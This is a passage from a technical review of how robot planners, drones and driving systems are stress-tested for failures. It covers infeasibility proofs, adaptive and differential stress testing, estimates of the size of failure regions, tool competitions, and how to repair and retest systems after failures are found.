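The second condition means that the start and the goal are on opposite sides of the surface, so any path between them would have to cross it, and the robot would be in collision at the crossing. In the earlier two-chamber example, once a plug fills the gap, a closed curve that surrounds one chamber and runs inside the walls and the plug would prove that no path exists.

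Their program runs PRM while it looks for a surface. It sorts PRM's samples into those that connect to the start (or the goal) and the rest, then trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary is the candidate surface. The program divides this surface into small pieces and checks them for collisions. If it finds collision-free points, the surface has a hole, so it passes those points back to PRM and trains the classifier again. Given enough time, the program finds either a path or a proof that no path exists, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

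Over 30 trials per scene, the average times were 8 and 22 seconds for two arms with five joints, and just under a minute in each of two scenes with six joints. The Franka arm in the box tests has seven joints. Li and Dantam expect more powerful graphics processors to handle seven joints in a reasonable time, but they did not test this. They reduced one of their arms to six joints by fixing the third. Doing the same to the Franka would weaken the proof, because the arm might need to move that joint to get past the boxes. The surface would also have to separate the start from every configuration in the goal region, whereas Li and Dantam's definition uses a single goal configuration.

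A proof also depends on the shapes in the collision checker. To save time, Li and Dantam represent the robot as a set of spheres. They describe the spheres in one place as enclosing the robot's parts and in another as inscribed in them. If spheres inside the links can't get through a gap, neither can the real arm. But spheres that stick out beyond the links may not fit through a gap that the real arm would clear, and the proof would be wrong.

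Rath and colleagues trace the obstacles' boundaries in configuration space without training a classifier. They start where the straight line from start to goal crosses a boundary, follow the boundary outwards in small steps, and test whether it separates the start from the goal. At each point they record the nearest physical obstacle, so they also learn which obstacles block the path. In a box test, if the recorded obstacles were only the table and the original clutter, the goal would have been unreachable before the tester added anything.

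Their method took less than 7 seconds for robots with four joints and between 82 and 261 seconds for those with five. With six joints, it ran out of graphics memory. If its steps are too large, the method can trace a narrow region incorrectly and report an open route as blocked, as they show in an artificial example. Their robot experiments don't measure how often this would happen in practice, because they include only scenes assumed to be infeasible. That assumption is based on PRM finding no path in 30 minutes, which doesn't prove that none exists.

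### Searching for failures that another planner avoids

These proofs have not yet been extended to robots with seven joints, so a tester may do better to search for scenes where the tested planner fails and another succeeds. Lee and colleagues developed this method, differential stress testing, for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Their ordinary search had found encounters that were hard to interpret, including one where an aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft below it and a third descending from above. It was unclear whether the aircraft had any satisfactory way out.

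The differential version runs two simulations side by side, one with the system under test and one with a baseline system. In simplified form, the search maximises

R_E · (F_test − F_base) − d_test + d_base + log p_test + log p_base.

Here, F is 1 if a system fails and 0 if it doesn't, and R_E is the reward for a failure. d is how far apart the aircraft stayed, and it counts only when there was no failure. p is the probability of the simulated events. The search therefore looks for likely encounters in which the tested system fails and the baseline keeps the aircraft well apart.

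Researchers searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for failures of the collision avoidance system ACAS X that its predecessor, TCAS, avoided, and kept the ten highest-scoring results from each encounter. Of these 27,000 results, 28 contained a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing very fast. TCAS prevented the near-collision by alerting both pilots earlier, so the failure was avoidable. The comparison also suggested that the failure occurred because ACAS X alerts later to reduce unnecessary alerts. When the researchers searched instead for failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided, they found 39 near-collisions.

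The two simulations use the same random seed, but once the systems give different advice, later events can differ too, so the baseline does not always succeed in exactly the same situation. An arm among fixed boxes avoids this problem because both planners face the same scene.

The baseline could be the same planner with a longer time limit. For example, a search could compare RRT at 5 seconds with RRT at 60 seconds to look for scenes where the shorter limit causes the failure. In the worst case, each comparison would take 65 seconds of planning instead of 5. The search would also miss any solvable scene where both versions fail.

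Dennis and colleagues use a similar comparison to create training environments for learned agents. They score each environment by regret:

regret = U(reference agent) − U(tested agent),

where U is the reward that an agent earns there. An adversary that only tries to minimise the tested agent's reward has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. With regret as the score, such a maze is worth nothing to the adversary, because the reference agent fails too. The same calculation works for planners if U is the success rate, as in this invented example:

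| Arrangement | Tested planner | Reference planner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| B | 20% | 95% | 75 points |
| C | 60% | 98% | 38 points |

A search for the lowest success rate would return A, which may have no path, while one for the highest regret would return B, where a path exists but the tested planner fails in most runs.

To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues calculate regret by subtracting the tested agent's average score from the reference agent's best score. In a planning test, the best score is 100% if any planner has found a valid path in that scene. In the first scene of the box tests, RRT's regret is 20.4 points with one heatmap box and 68.2 points with three. With five boxes it is zero, as it would be in an easy scene where RRT always succeeded.

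Regret measured this way can be too low, because the reference planners may also have missed a path. If anyone found a valid path in one of the five-box scenes, regret for that scene would rise from zero to 100 points for all three planners.

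## Does a found failure mark a fragile region or an isolated point?

After a tester sets aside the unsolvable scenes, the remaining failures are arrangements where a path exists but the planner usually misses it. Each may lie in a fragile region, where the planner fails for every arrangement within several centimetres, or it may be an isolated point, where the planner succeeds once one box moves by a centimetre. People don't put a bowl down in exactly the same place twice, so a working robot will encounter a broad fragile region much more often than an isolated point.

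If perturbations x follow a probability density p(x), and F is the set of all perturbations that make the planner fail, the failure probability is

P(F) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all x in F.

A search that returns one failure gives the tester the density p at one point of the failure set F, but not the size of F. For example, suppose region A has a density of 10 and a volume of 10⁻⁶, while region B has a density of 0.1 and a volume of 0.01. The density is 100 times higher in A, but A has a total probability of only 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ for B.

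Volumes become very small when a perturbation has many parameters. Two boxes have six position coordinates between them. If the planner fails only when each coordinate lies within a particular 10% of its range, the failures fill

0.1⁶ = 0.000001

of the whole volume, or one millionth. A tester who placed the boxes uniformly at random would need about three million placements for a 95% chance of hitting the region once. Yet the region is not narrow in any practical sense. If each coordinate has a range of 60 cm, the failing band is 6 cm wide, and from its middle the tester can shift either box by up to 3 cm along each axis without the planner recovering. A failure can therefore be rare under random placement and still survive small changes.

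The result of nudging a failure also depends on where in the region the search stopped. If it stopped in the middle, random shifts of up to 3 cm per coordinate never leave the region. At a corner, each of the six coordinates has an even chance of leaving, so only 1 in 2⁶ = 64 nudged arrangements still fails.

### Perception errors that crash a driving planner

Sadeghi and colleagues slightly perturbed the failures they had found for two driving planners in CARLA, a driving simulator. An optimisation-based planner had to overtake a stationary vehicle, turn left across oncoming traffic and turn right into traffic. A simpler planner, which follows a path and adjusts its speed to the car ahead, had to follow one car at constant speed and another that overtakes a stationary vehicle.

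They had first tuned the system against a statistical model of the errors made by BEVFusion, an object detector that combines camera and lidar data. With the chosen settings, the car had no collisions in 100 random samples of these errors in each scenario.

The search for crashes then ran in two phases. The first used bisection to shorten the deletion of one vehicle, finding the latest moment at which the deletion could begin and then the earliest at which it could end. The second took random steps that restored some detections with slight errors to raise the perception score. To save time, the other vehicles replayed recorded movements, and the random search simulated only changes that improved the score.

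The table gives the missed detections and the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure where 1 means perfect perception. Every row describes drives that break a driving rule.

| Scenario | Missed after bisection | Score | Missed after random search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 172 of 465 | 0.79 | 148 of 475 | 0.81 |
| Follow an overtaking car | 69 of 682 | 0.94 | 67 of 682 | 0.94 |
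| Overtake | 63 of 341 | 0.89 | 22 of 728 | 0.96 |
| Turn right | 70 of 817 | 0.95 | 27 of 627 | 0.97 |
| Turn left | 48 of 378 | 0.93 | 1 of 390 | 0.98 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and an average position error of 6 cm were enough to cause a failure. Random search helped much less against the path-following planner. Most of the errors scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on recorded data. That comparison somewhat favours the attacks because the system received the true size and speed of every vehicle, which a real detector also gets partly wrong.

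The errors were also plausible under the statistical model, with likelihoods between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those for real detector output. This is weaker evidence that they are common than it seems, because a high density may only mean that the sequence is closer to perfect than usual. In a model with 100 independent, normally distributed errors, for example, a sequence with no error at all has a density about e⁵⁰ times that of an ordinary draw, yet it practically never occurs. When Sadeghi and colleagues searched directly for the highest likelihood, the attacks they found had average position errors of 1 cm or less.

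For the nudging test, they randomly switched detections on or off and added random noise to the positions, at increasing strengths. They tried ten random perturbations and averaged the results over all scenarios. The share of drives that still broke a rule fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. They conclude that the failures are relatively isolated.

The search probably explains part of this, because it stops at the edge of the failing set, where most small changes lead out of the set. The failing set also includes cases where the planner never receives any data about the other car, and small changes to those would rarely prevent the crash. The errors found are better described as the narrow end of a large set of failures than as isolated points. Repeating the test on the errors from the bisection phase, or on longer deletions, would show how quickly the set widens.

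Sadeghi and colleagues argue that even isolated failures matter, because nobody knows their total probability. A million separate regions, each with a probability of one in a billion per drive, would together cause a crash in one drive in 1,000. Computing the total would require the whole set of failing errors and the integral of the likelihood over that set, and neither is available in practice. They therefore can't show whether the total is above or below a given safety threshold.

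Their 100 crash-free drives per scenario don't rule out a crash rate as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the exact 95% interval. Even that limit is too low, because they chose the settings that produced no crashes.

### The most likely path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing uses the disturbance model during the search. A simulation runs in time steps, and at each step t the environment applies a disturbance x_t, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, with density p(x_t | s_t) in the current state s_t. Lee and colleagues look for the sequence that

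maximises ∏ p(x_t | s_t), such that the final state is a failure.

They give this task to a reinforcement learning agent that chooses the disturbances. Its reward has the same parts as in differential stress testing, but without the baseline system. Among the runs that fail, the most likely one receives the highest reward, because adding the logarithms of the densities gives the logarithm of their product.

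For example, a drone might face a sideways gust each second, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and hit a wall if four gusts add up to at least 4. The probability density is proportional to e⁻⁸ for one gust of 4 followed by calm, and to e⁻² for four gusts of 1. The four moderate gusts are about 400 times as likely, so the search should return them.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound applies to individual sequences, not to the total probability of failure. In the gust example, the total failure probability is 2.3%. With 100 gusts and a wall at 20, it is still 2.3%, but the density of the most likely failing sequence is about 10⁻⁴¹. The bound also holds only if the search found the true maximum, and Koren and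 colleagues warn that it can settle on a local maximum.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of the aircraft system ACAS X. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to an alert, so the pilot began to climb while below the other aircraft. This sequence had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

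Another encounter, in which one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply, had a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Lee and colleagues judge it very unlikely in operation, although its density is 12 times that of the previous encounter. The two densities aren't directly comparable, because one sequence lasted 36 seconds and the other 48, and each extra second multiplies the sequence's density by another density.

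The 18% find rate also does not measure how often collisions occur, because the search chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause trouble. In nearly six million simulated encounters with sampled manoeuvres, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of 0.017%. For the 82 encounters in which the search found no collision, it remains unclear whether none was possible or the search missed one.

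Lee and colleagues grouped the failures by hand to find common features. The groups included badly timed altitude crossings, high turn and descent rates, and pilots who at first manoeuvred against the advice they received. A group describes a condition under which the system fails, which helps a developer more than a single trajectory does, but the size of the failure region remains unknown.

### Estimating the probability of the whole set

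The direct way to estimate P(F) is to draw perturbations from p and count failures, which is hopeless for a region with a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling draws from another density q that produces more failures, and then corrects for the change:

P(F) ≈ (1/n) · Σ p(x_i) / q(x_i), summed over the draws x_i that fail.

In the example with two boxes, a tester who has found the region could make half of the draws near it and half over the whole volume. Suppose the nearby draws come from a block that contains the region and covers 20% of each coordinate's range. The region then fills 1/64 of the block. Out of 10,000 draws, about 78 will fail, each with a weight p/q of about 0.000128, and the estimate is

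78 × 0.000128 / 10,000 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

with a standard error of about 11%. Ordinary sampling would need 78 million draws to produce as many failures.

This estimate would be too low by a factor of 11 if the sampling missed a second failing region elsewhere, ten times as large. The 5,000 draws over the whole volume would have only a 5% chance of hitting that region, and if they all missed, the error would not be visible in the results. Importance sampling can measure a known region efficiently, but it still depends on a search to find the important regions.

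Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, draw many failures at once instead of optimising towards one. With p₀(y) as the prior density of a disturbance y, and J(y) as the cost of the behaviour that results, they sample from a density proportional to

p₀(y) · e^J(y).

Disturbances that are both likely and high-cost are sampled most often. In the sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a chain repeatedly proposes a small change to the disturbance and accepts it if the density rises, and sometimes if it falls. Accepting some decreases lets the chain leave one group of failures and find another. This may happen rarely when the groups are far apart, so Dawson and Fan run several chains from different starting points and can introduce the cost gradually.

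The draws don't directly estimate how often each failure occurs. If region A has a prior probability of 1% and a cost of 1, and region B has a prior probability of 0.1% and a cost of 4, then B receives about twice as many draws as A despite being ten times rarer. Measuring the cost in different units would change this ratio.

Dawson and Fan compared their predicted failures with 100,000 randomly sampled disturbances. For a drone formation and a power grid, predictions from two simpler methods, based on random sampling and gradient descent, suggested that the repaired designs no longer failed, while the random disturbances still produced a long tail of failures. Only the Markov chain methods predicted the worst cases accurately. But if a failure region has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 random cases would miss it nine times out of ten, so this check can't confirm that the Markov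 chain methods found every failure region.

All of these probabilities depend on the disturbance model. In the power grid, Dawson and Fan treat line failures as independent, each with a probability of 5%. Two particular lines then fail together once in 400 cases, but storms that hit both would make this much more common. Dawson and Fan list the need to know the prior as a notable limitation. Adaptive stress testing has the same limitation, since it needs accurate models of everyone and everything in the scene. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore argue for keeping the search for failures separate from the estimate of their probability, because a failure found by a search remains a failure even if the error model is wrong.

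For a robot arm at a kitchen table, a tester would need to know how people leave bowls and jugs on the table. Photographs of real tables could supply a rough model of these arrangements.

Dawson and Fan's faster, gradient-based version also requires a simulator that a computer can differentiate almost everywhere. A planner that returns only success or failure gives no useful gradient, so the tester would have to use a smoother measure, such as clearance, or the slower version that needs no gradients.

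### The drone testing competitions

In a series of competitions, researchers have looked for many different failures of the same system. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition, organised by the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop. Contestants wrote programs that place boxes in front of a simulated drone running PX4-Avoidance, an open-source system that detects obstacles with a camera and steers around them.

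A test could contain up to four boxes, which had to stand on the ground inside a marked area and be taller than the drone's flight height. The boxes also had to leave the mission physically feasible. A test was invalid if a long wall stopped the drone without any safety violation, so contestants could not earn points by blocking every path.

A flight counted as unsafe if the drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle. It earned 1 point for a minimum distance between 1 and 1.5 m, 2 points between 0.25 and 1 m, and 5 points below 0.25 m. Because the same boxes can produce different flights, the organisers simulated each test five times and averaged the points. They gave more credit to tests with fewer boxes and shorter flights, and penalised tests with almost identical trajectories.

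The feasibility rule allows missions in which the drone can't avoid flying close to an obstacle. For example, if the only route runs between two boxes 2.5 m apart, the drone must come within 1.25 m of at least one of them. A stricter rule would require a route that stays at least 1.5 m from every obstacle.

Six tools and a baseline each had 200 simulations per mission for six missions. WOGAN-UAV, which trains a generative neural network to propose tests, won with 53.69 points. TUMB, which uses tree search, scored 52.00, and the baseline, Surrealist, scored 9.67. Every tool found valid failures in at least three missions, so the system's failures were not hard to find.

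The second edition, as Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025) report in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, used three missions and ranked the tools by failure detection and diversity. The International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation (ICST) hosted a parallel contest. Shrinah and Bennett (2025), in *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation*, give the combined results, where a lower final score is better:

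| Tool | Failure score | Diversity score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 17.26 | 2.57 | 6.50 |
| Evolv-1 | 13.04 | 2.57 | 7.75 |
| TGen-UQ | 1.95 | 2.84 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 4.52 | 1.47 | 12.00 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | 6.21 | 0.60 | 12.00 |
| OptObstacles | 0.44 | 2.75 | 13.25 |

Diversity here means that the areas of two tests overlap little. The final scores fit a formula that sums each tool's ranks over the three missions, with failure ranks weighted three times as heavily as diversity ranks. TGen-UQ, which places obstacles by reinforcement learning, therefore finished ahead of Surrealist with less than a third of Surrealist's failure score. A tool could also earn diversity points for tests that revealed no failures. On one mission, OptObstacles ranked first for diversity with a failure score of zero. A high diversity score shows that a tool tried different arrangements,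 but it is evidence of several fragile regions only if those arrangements cause failures.

The winning entry samples tests at random from a narrow family. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, noticed that two obstacles can force the drone into an S-shaped path that passes close to both. Their program puts one box across the flight path and a longer one at right angles to it. The gap between them is small enough to keep the drone close to both boxes, but large enough that the planner can probably still find a route.

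The program then runs each candidate in a fast simulator that contains the drone's real planner but only a crude model of its motion. If the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle, the program repeats the test in the full simulator and keeps it only if the flight is unsafe again. According to Shrinah and Bennett, 1,000 evaluations take about 1.5 hours in the fast simulator and about 100 hours in the full one.

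The confirmation step removes false alarms, but it can't recover failures that the fast simulator missed. The crude motion model may predict a safe flight when the drone's real controller would overshoot a turn and clip a box, in which case the full simulator never runs that test. Sending a random sample of the rejected tests to the full simulator would show how often this happens.

Finding this many failures by random sampling is some evidence of a broad fragile region. If the failures were isolated points, random draws from the family would rarely have hit them, even with fast screening. The S-shaped family also gives developers a usable description of the region, although neither paper measures what share of the family fails.

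ICST's *Competition Overview* for 2026 again asks for diverse and effective tests of PX4-Avoidance that cause crashes or significant deviations from the flight path.

### From failures to a region

A tester can combine these methods to measure a region. Suppose a search finds one box position where RRT fails in 18 of 20 five-second runs. The two successes prove that a path exists.

1. Fix a threshold. A position might count as failing if at least half of 20 runs fail. A position with a true failure rate of 40% will still reach this threshold about one time in four, so the border of the region will be blurred, and positions close to the threshold need more runs.
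2. Perturb the failure. The tester moves the box in random directions by 1, 2, 4 and 8 cm and records the share of positions that still fail at each distance. Because the search may have stopped at an edge, the tester then repeats this from the centre of the failing positions.
3. Resample the rest of the permitted volume. Nudges find only what lies close to a known failure, so the tester also draws positions at random and starts new searches elsewhere, including where the occupancy heatmap has low scores.
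4. Cluster the failures. Two failures belong to the same region if a chain of failing positions connects them. The tester can check positions along the line between them, and try a detour through other known failures if the line contains successes.
5. Estimate the size from new draws. The positions that helped to locate the region would bias the estimate, because the tester chose many of them for being close to a failure.

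In the last step, the tester puts a block around the cluster, with a small margin, and draws positions uniformly inside it. Suppose the block measures 12 × 10 × 6 cm, or 720 cm³, and 50 of 200 positions fail. The fragile region then fills about 25% of the block, or 180 cm³. The 95% Wilson interval for the failing share is 19.5% to 31.4%, which gives a volume between about 140 and 226 cm³. The 4,000 planner runs take at most five and a half hours.

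In the tabletop tests, a corridor 60 cm long with a 30 cm radius has a volume of about 170,000 cm³, so this region would fill roughly 0.1% of it. A tester who placed one box at random 500 times would miss the region about 59% of the time. If the tester has a model of where people put things, they can draw the positions from it instead and estimate a probability in the same way.

If none of 200 random positions within 1 cm of a failure fails, the exact 95% interval still allows failures to fill up to 1.8% of that neighbourhood. The interval applies only to that neighbourhood, not to regions the search missed.

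## How can the results be used to make planning more robust?

Finding a fragile region helps a developer decide where to start, but not how to repair the planner. Tang and colleagues suggested that the attack could guide repairs but did not test this. Other groups have attacked, repaired and retested their systems, mostly learned policies that they could retrain on the failures. For classical planners, developers have to base their choice of repair more on what is known about how those planners fail.

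### Matching the repair to the failure

| Finding | Evidence for it | Repairs to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The task is blocked | A proof that no path exists or, more weakly, a long search that finds none | Move the clutter, the fixtures or the robot's base; widen the goal region |
| The planner missed a path | A longer run or another planner finds a valid path | More time, sampling aimed at narrow passages, a second planner |
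| An optimiser is stuck in a local minimum | It succeeds from a different starting trajectory | Several starting trajectories, different cost weights |
| A learned policy fails in a solvable scene | A planner finds a path that the robot can follow | Training data that includes similar scenes |

If the task is blocked, changing the planner will not help. Widening the goal region is often the cheapest repair, because it may not require new hardware. If the robot can take a cup from the left as well as from the front, an obstacle in front of the cup matters less. The developer has to check that the rest of the task still works with the new grasp, since a robot holding a cup from the wrong side may not be able to pour from it.

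Giving the planner more time helps when it sometimes succeeds. In the first scene of the box tests, RRT succeeded in 31.8% of five-second runs with three heatmap boxes. Six independent attempts would take at most 30 seconds and have about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.682⁶).

Adding a different planner may help no more than running another copy of the first. In the same scene, PRM* succeeded in 38.6% of runs and BKPIECE in 22.4%. Running both in parallel with RRT for five seconds would succeed about 67.5% of the time, while three copies of RRT with different random seeds would reach 68.3%. A second planner is more useful if it does well in the scenes where the first does badly, so the developer should compare the two scene by scene.

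An optimiser that starts from a straight line may need a few starting trajectories that bend to either side of the obstacle. Raising the weight on collisions can also help, as it did for the drone planners that Vemprala and Kapoor attacked. Smoothness then has relatively less weight, so the developer should check that ordinary paths haven't become jerkier.

The occupancy heatmap could help the developer choose a position for the robot's base. For each candidate position, the developer would rebuild the map and calculate the share of the corridor's heat that five boxes can cover. Evaluating twenty positions would take about seven hours. A low share would suggest that the arm's configurations are spread over more of the workspace. However, the map can miss narrow gaps, so the developer would still need to run the planner at the best few positions.

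### One cluttered work cell

In this invented example, a seven-joint arm picks parts from a tray and carries them past a tool rack to a machine. Workers sometimes leave a carton on the table. A search over carton positions finds one, between the tray and the rack, where RRT succeeds in 22% of five-second runs, compared with 97% without a carton.

The developers run PRM for 30 minutes with the carton in place, and it finds a valid path. The task is therefore possible, but the forearm has to pass between the carton and the rack with 1 cm to spare. They then move the carton around and find that RRT usually fails when the carton is anywhere within a region 8 cm wide. Workers could easily leave a carton there, so the failure is worth repairing.

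Six attempts would raise the success rate to about 77%, but they could take 30 seconds, and the machine needs a part every 20 seconds. The developers instead move the rack back 10 cm. RRT now succeeds in 96% of runs with the carton in its old position.

A search of the new layout finds another bad position for the carton, on the far side of the tray, where RRT succeeds in 58% of runs. It succeeded there in 90% of runs before the change, but the rack now stands where the elbow used to swing. The developers move the rack forward by 4 cm and turn the tray, and the next search finds no position with a success rate below 85%.

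Finally, the developers test arrangements that they copied from photographs of the cell and had not used in any search. They then test the robot's normal tasks with nothing added. The arm still delivers parts in 97% of runs, but it can no longer reach the last tool on the rack. The carton tests could not have revealed this because none of them included a tool change. The developers move that tool to a free slot and repeat the tests.

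### Reshaping objects until a policy fails

Goel and colleagues presented a complete cycle of attack and repair at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning. They changed the shape of the object that the robot handles to test manipulation policies, not path planners, so their results are better evidence about retraining than about repairing RRT or rearranging a work cell.

The program represents an object as a mesh of small triangles. It moves a few surface points, called handles, and holds others, called anchors, in place. A user can choose the handles, or a vision-language model can choose them from marked pictures of the object. Each triangle has a matrix that describes how it stretches and turns. The program adjusts these matrices until the handles reach their new positions, so the surrounding surface bends smoothly instead of forming a spike at each handle.

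The search tests ten shapes at a time in simulation. It keeps the shapes with which the policy succeeds least often, changes a random half of the handle displacements in each, and tests again. After ten rounds, which take half an hour to four hours on one graphics processor, it returns the worst shape found.

In a stricter version, the user also limits how far the handles move on average. If dᵢ is the displacement of handle i, and there are M handles, the limit is

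(1/M) · Σ ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ τ.

The program scales down the handle movements of any shape that exceeds the limit τ. For example, if three handles move by 2, 4 and 6 mm and τ is 2 mm, it halves all three movements.

The table shows how far the success rate fell with the worst shape, as a percentage of the rate with the original object. Each row gives results for one method of choosing handles, with and without the limit.

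| Task | Fall without the limit | Fall with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76.3% | 58.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, policy without a camera | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Inserting a plug, policy with 3D camera data | 71.7% | 43.4% |

Randomly displacing the handles chosen by the vision-language model lowered the grasping policy's success by 65.1%, compared with 76.3% for the full search. Since random changes caused so many failures, those failures probably don't depend on one very precise shape.

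To repair the insertion policies, Goel and colleagues retrained them on the original plug and the shapes that had caused failures. They trained one copy of the camera-free policy on each of two shapes, and the camera-based policy on five shapes together. They then 3D-printed the first two shapes and tested the retrained policies on a real xArm 6 robot arm without further training.

| Training shapes | Setting | Success on those shapes, before and after | Success on the original plug, before and after |
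|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | Simulation | 25.0% → 87.8% | 96% → 87.5% |
| Shape 1 | Real arm | 22.5% → 90.0% | 90% → 85% |
| Shape 2 | Simulation | 45.0% → 93.8% | 96% → 96.0% |
| Shape 2 | Real arm | 55.0% → 82.5% | 90% → 95% |
| Five shapes | Simulation | 31.3% → 81.3% | 86% → 87.3% |

The retrained policies could insert the plugs, so the original failures were avoidable. The simulated failures and repairs also carried over well to the real arm. Two printed household objects caused similar failures in a separate grasping test. Over 20 attempts per object, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. The grasping policy was not retrained.

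Goel and colleagues say that retraining did not reduce performance on the original plug. Four of the five rows fit that claim, including the real arm's, where the drop from 90% to 85% is only two attempts in 40. But the simulated policy trained on Shape 1 lost 8.5 percentage points on the original plug, which is hard to explain by chance with 128 attempts per measurement. This is possibly because the policy's listed inputs include the positions of the arm and the socket but not the plug's shape, so it may have had to compromise on one way of moving for both plugs.

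Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the robot meets the difficult shape. In simulation, the repair gains 62.8 points on Shape 1 and loses 8.5 on the original. If f is the share of plugs that have Shape 1, and all failures are equally costly, the repair raises overall success only when

62.8f > 8.5(1 − f),

which means that f must be above about 12%. A factory where one plug in 50 is deformed this way would be better off with the old policy.

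The published results don't show how far the repair generalises. Goel and colleagues report no results for the policy trained on Shape 1 when tested on Shape 2, or the reverse, although both printed plugs were available. They also report no new search against the retrained policies. Such a search takes up to four hours and would have been a quick way to check whether a slightly different plug still made the policies fail.

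### What training against attacks can cost

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, trained vision-language-action policies to withstand attacks on their sensors. An attacker might shine a laser into the camera or use ultrasound to disrupt its image stabiliser and blur the picture. Lu and colleagues simulated six camera attacks on four policies, then retrained the policies with attacks of random type and strength in 30% of the data.

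The benefits varied widely. OpenVLA's success rate on one group of tasks rose from 0% to 66.6% under medium ultrasound blur, but only from 0.6% to 3.4% under an attack that cuts out part of the image and joins the rest together. On long tasks with a misleading pattern projected into the picture, its success rate fell slightly, from 14.0% to 11.8%, so the claim that performance improved in every case is too strong.

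Lu and colleagues report an average loss of about 3% on tasks without an attack. Their published success rates fall by only 1.4 percentage points when averaged over all four policies and four groups of tasks. The loss was larger for π0 on long tasks, where its success rate dropped from 85.2% to 77.4%.

They describe the result as robustness to unfamiliar disturbances, but the retest used the same six types of attack as the training. Training without one type and then testing on it would have given better evidence for that claim. The retests were also in simulation, where the attacks had much weaker effects than on a real arm. Before retraining, π0 completed at least 30.8% of simulated tasks even under the strongest ultrasound blur, but only one of ten attempts with the physical robot. The real task was different, but the gap is large enough that the improvement in simulation is an unreliable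 guide to how the retrained robot would perform in reality.

Adversarial training can cost much more. In its usual form, it looks for network parameters θ that

minimise the average of max L( f_θ(xᵢ + μ), yᵢ ), where the maximum is over all changes μ with ‖μ‖ ≤ ε.

Here, xᵢ is a training input, such as a camera image, yᵢ is the correct output, and L measures the network's error. The network trains on the worst change to each input that the budget ε allows, or on an approximation of it. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) concluded that robots trained this way performed worse overall because they lost more in ordinary performance than they gained in robustness.

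Researchers later developed several ways to reduce this loss, including larger networks and different training procedures. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested these methods with 456 models across three tasks: driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. The methods improved the tradeoff a little, but the harm to ordinary performance still outweighed the benefits by an order of magnitude.

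For the driving task, Lechner and colleagues trained networks to steer from camera images collected in summer and winter, then ran 400 simulated drives for each combination of network and attack budget. No network trained with a large attack budget could keep the car safely on the road. Robustness to small pixel changes also did not carry over to ordinary changes in season and light, as none of the adversarially trained networks could handle autumn or night-time images, which were absent from the training data.

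These results may be consistent with the small losses that Lu and colleagues measured. Their policies are much larger, only 30% of their data contained attacks, and they drew those attacks at random instead of choosing the worst available for each image. Any of these differences could explain the smaller losses, and neither group ran an experiment that would separate their effects.

The share of attacked data matters for walking robots too. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that makes a four-legged robot fall. The attacker can push the robot, give it hazardous commands or add errors to its sensed orientation. They then retrained the walking controller with some simulated robots under attack and the rest under ordinary random disturbances. They warn that attacking too many robots can make the controller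 overly conservative.

The attacks must also resemble conditions that the robot could meet. Otherwise, the retrained controller might give up some ordinary performance to handle disturbances that never occur. Without a smoothness constraint, the attacker's learned disturbances jumped between extremes, while real errors in the robot's estimated orientation changed more gradually, so Shi and colleagues penalised abrupt changes.

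### Searching again after the repair

Shi and colleagues also show that retraining a controller against one attack can leave it vulnerable to a similar one. They commanded a simulated robot to walk forwards at 0.4 m/s on flat ground, and let the attacker push it with up to 100 N along each axis. At first they allowed sideways pushes in only one direction, and the attacker learned to knock the robot over. They retrained the controller against these pushes, then trained a new attacker that could push from both sides. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes in the direction the first attacker could not use.

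A test that only replayed the original pushes would have missed this. The weakness may have existed all along, undetected because the first attacker could not find it, or retraining may have made it worse. Running the new attacker's search against the original controller would help distinguish these possibilities. The result is a reason for developers to include in the retest perturbations that the first search did not allow but the robot could plausibly meet.

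The program in *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) alternates between changing the system and searching for new failures of the changed version. It searches again because a repaired system may handle every failure found earlier and still fail elsewhere. It also keeps a varied set of failures, because retraining on many similar ones can make the system fit those cases too closely.

In simplified form, it samples repaired systems with a probability density proportional to

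p₀(θ) · exp( −(1/n) · Σ max( J(θ, φᵢ) − J*, 0 ) ).

The system's parameters are θ, the n current failures are φ₁ to φₙ, and J is the cost of the resulting behaviour. A cost above J* counts as a failure. The exponential is larger for systems that handle the current failures, while p₀ is larger for those close to the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

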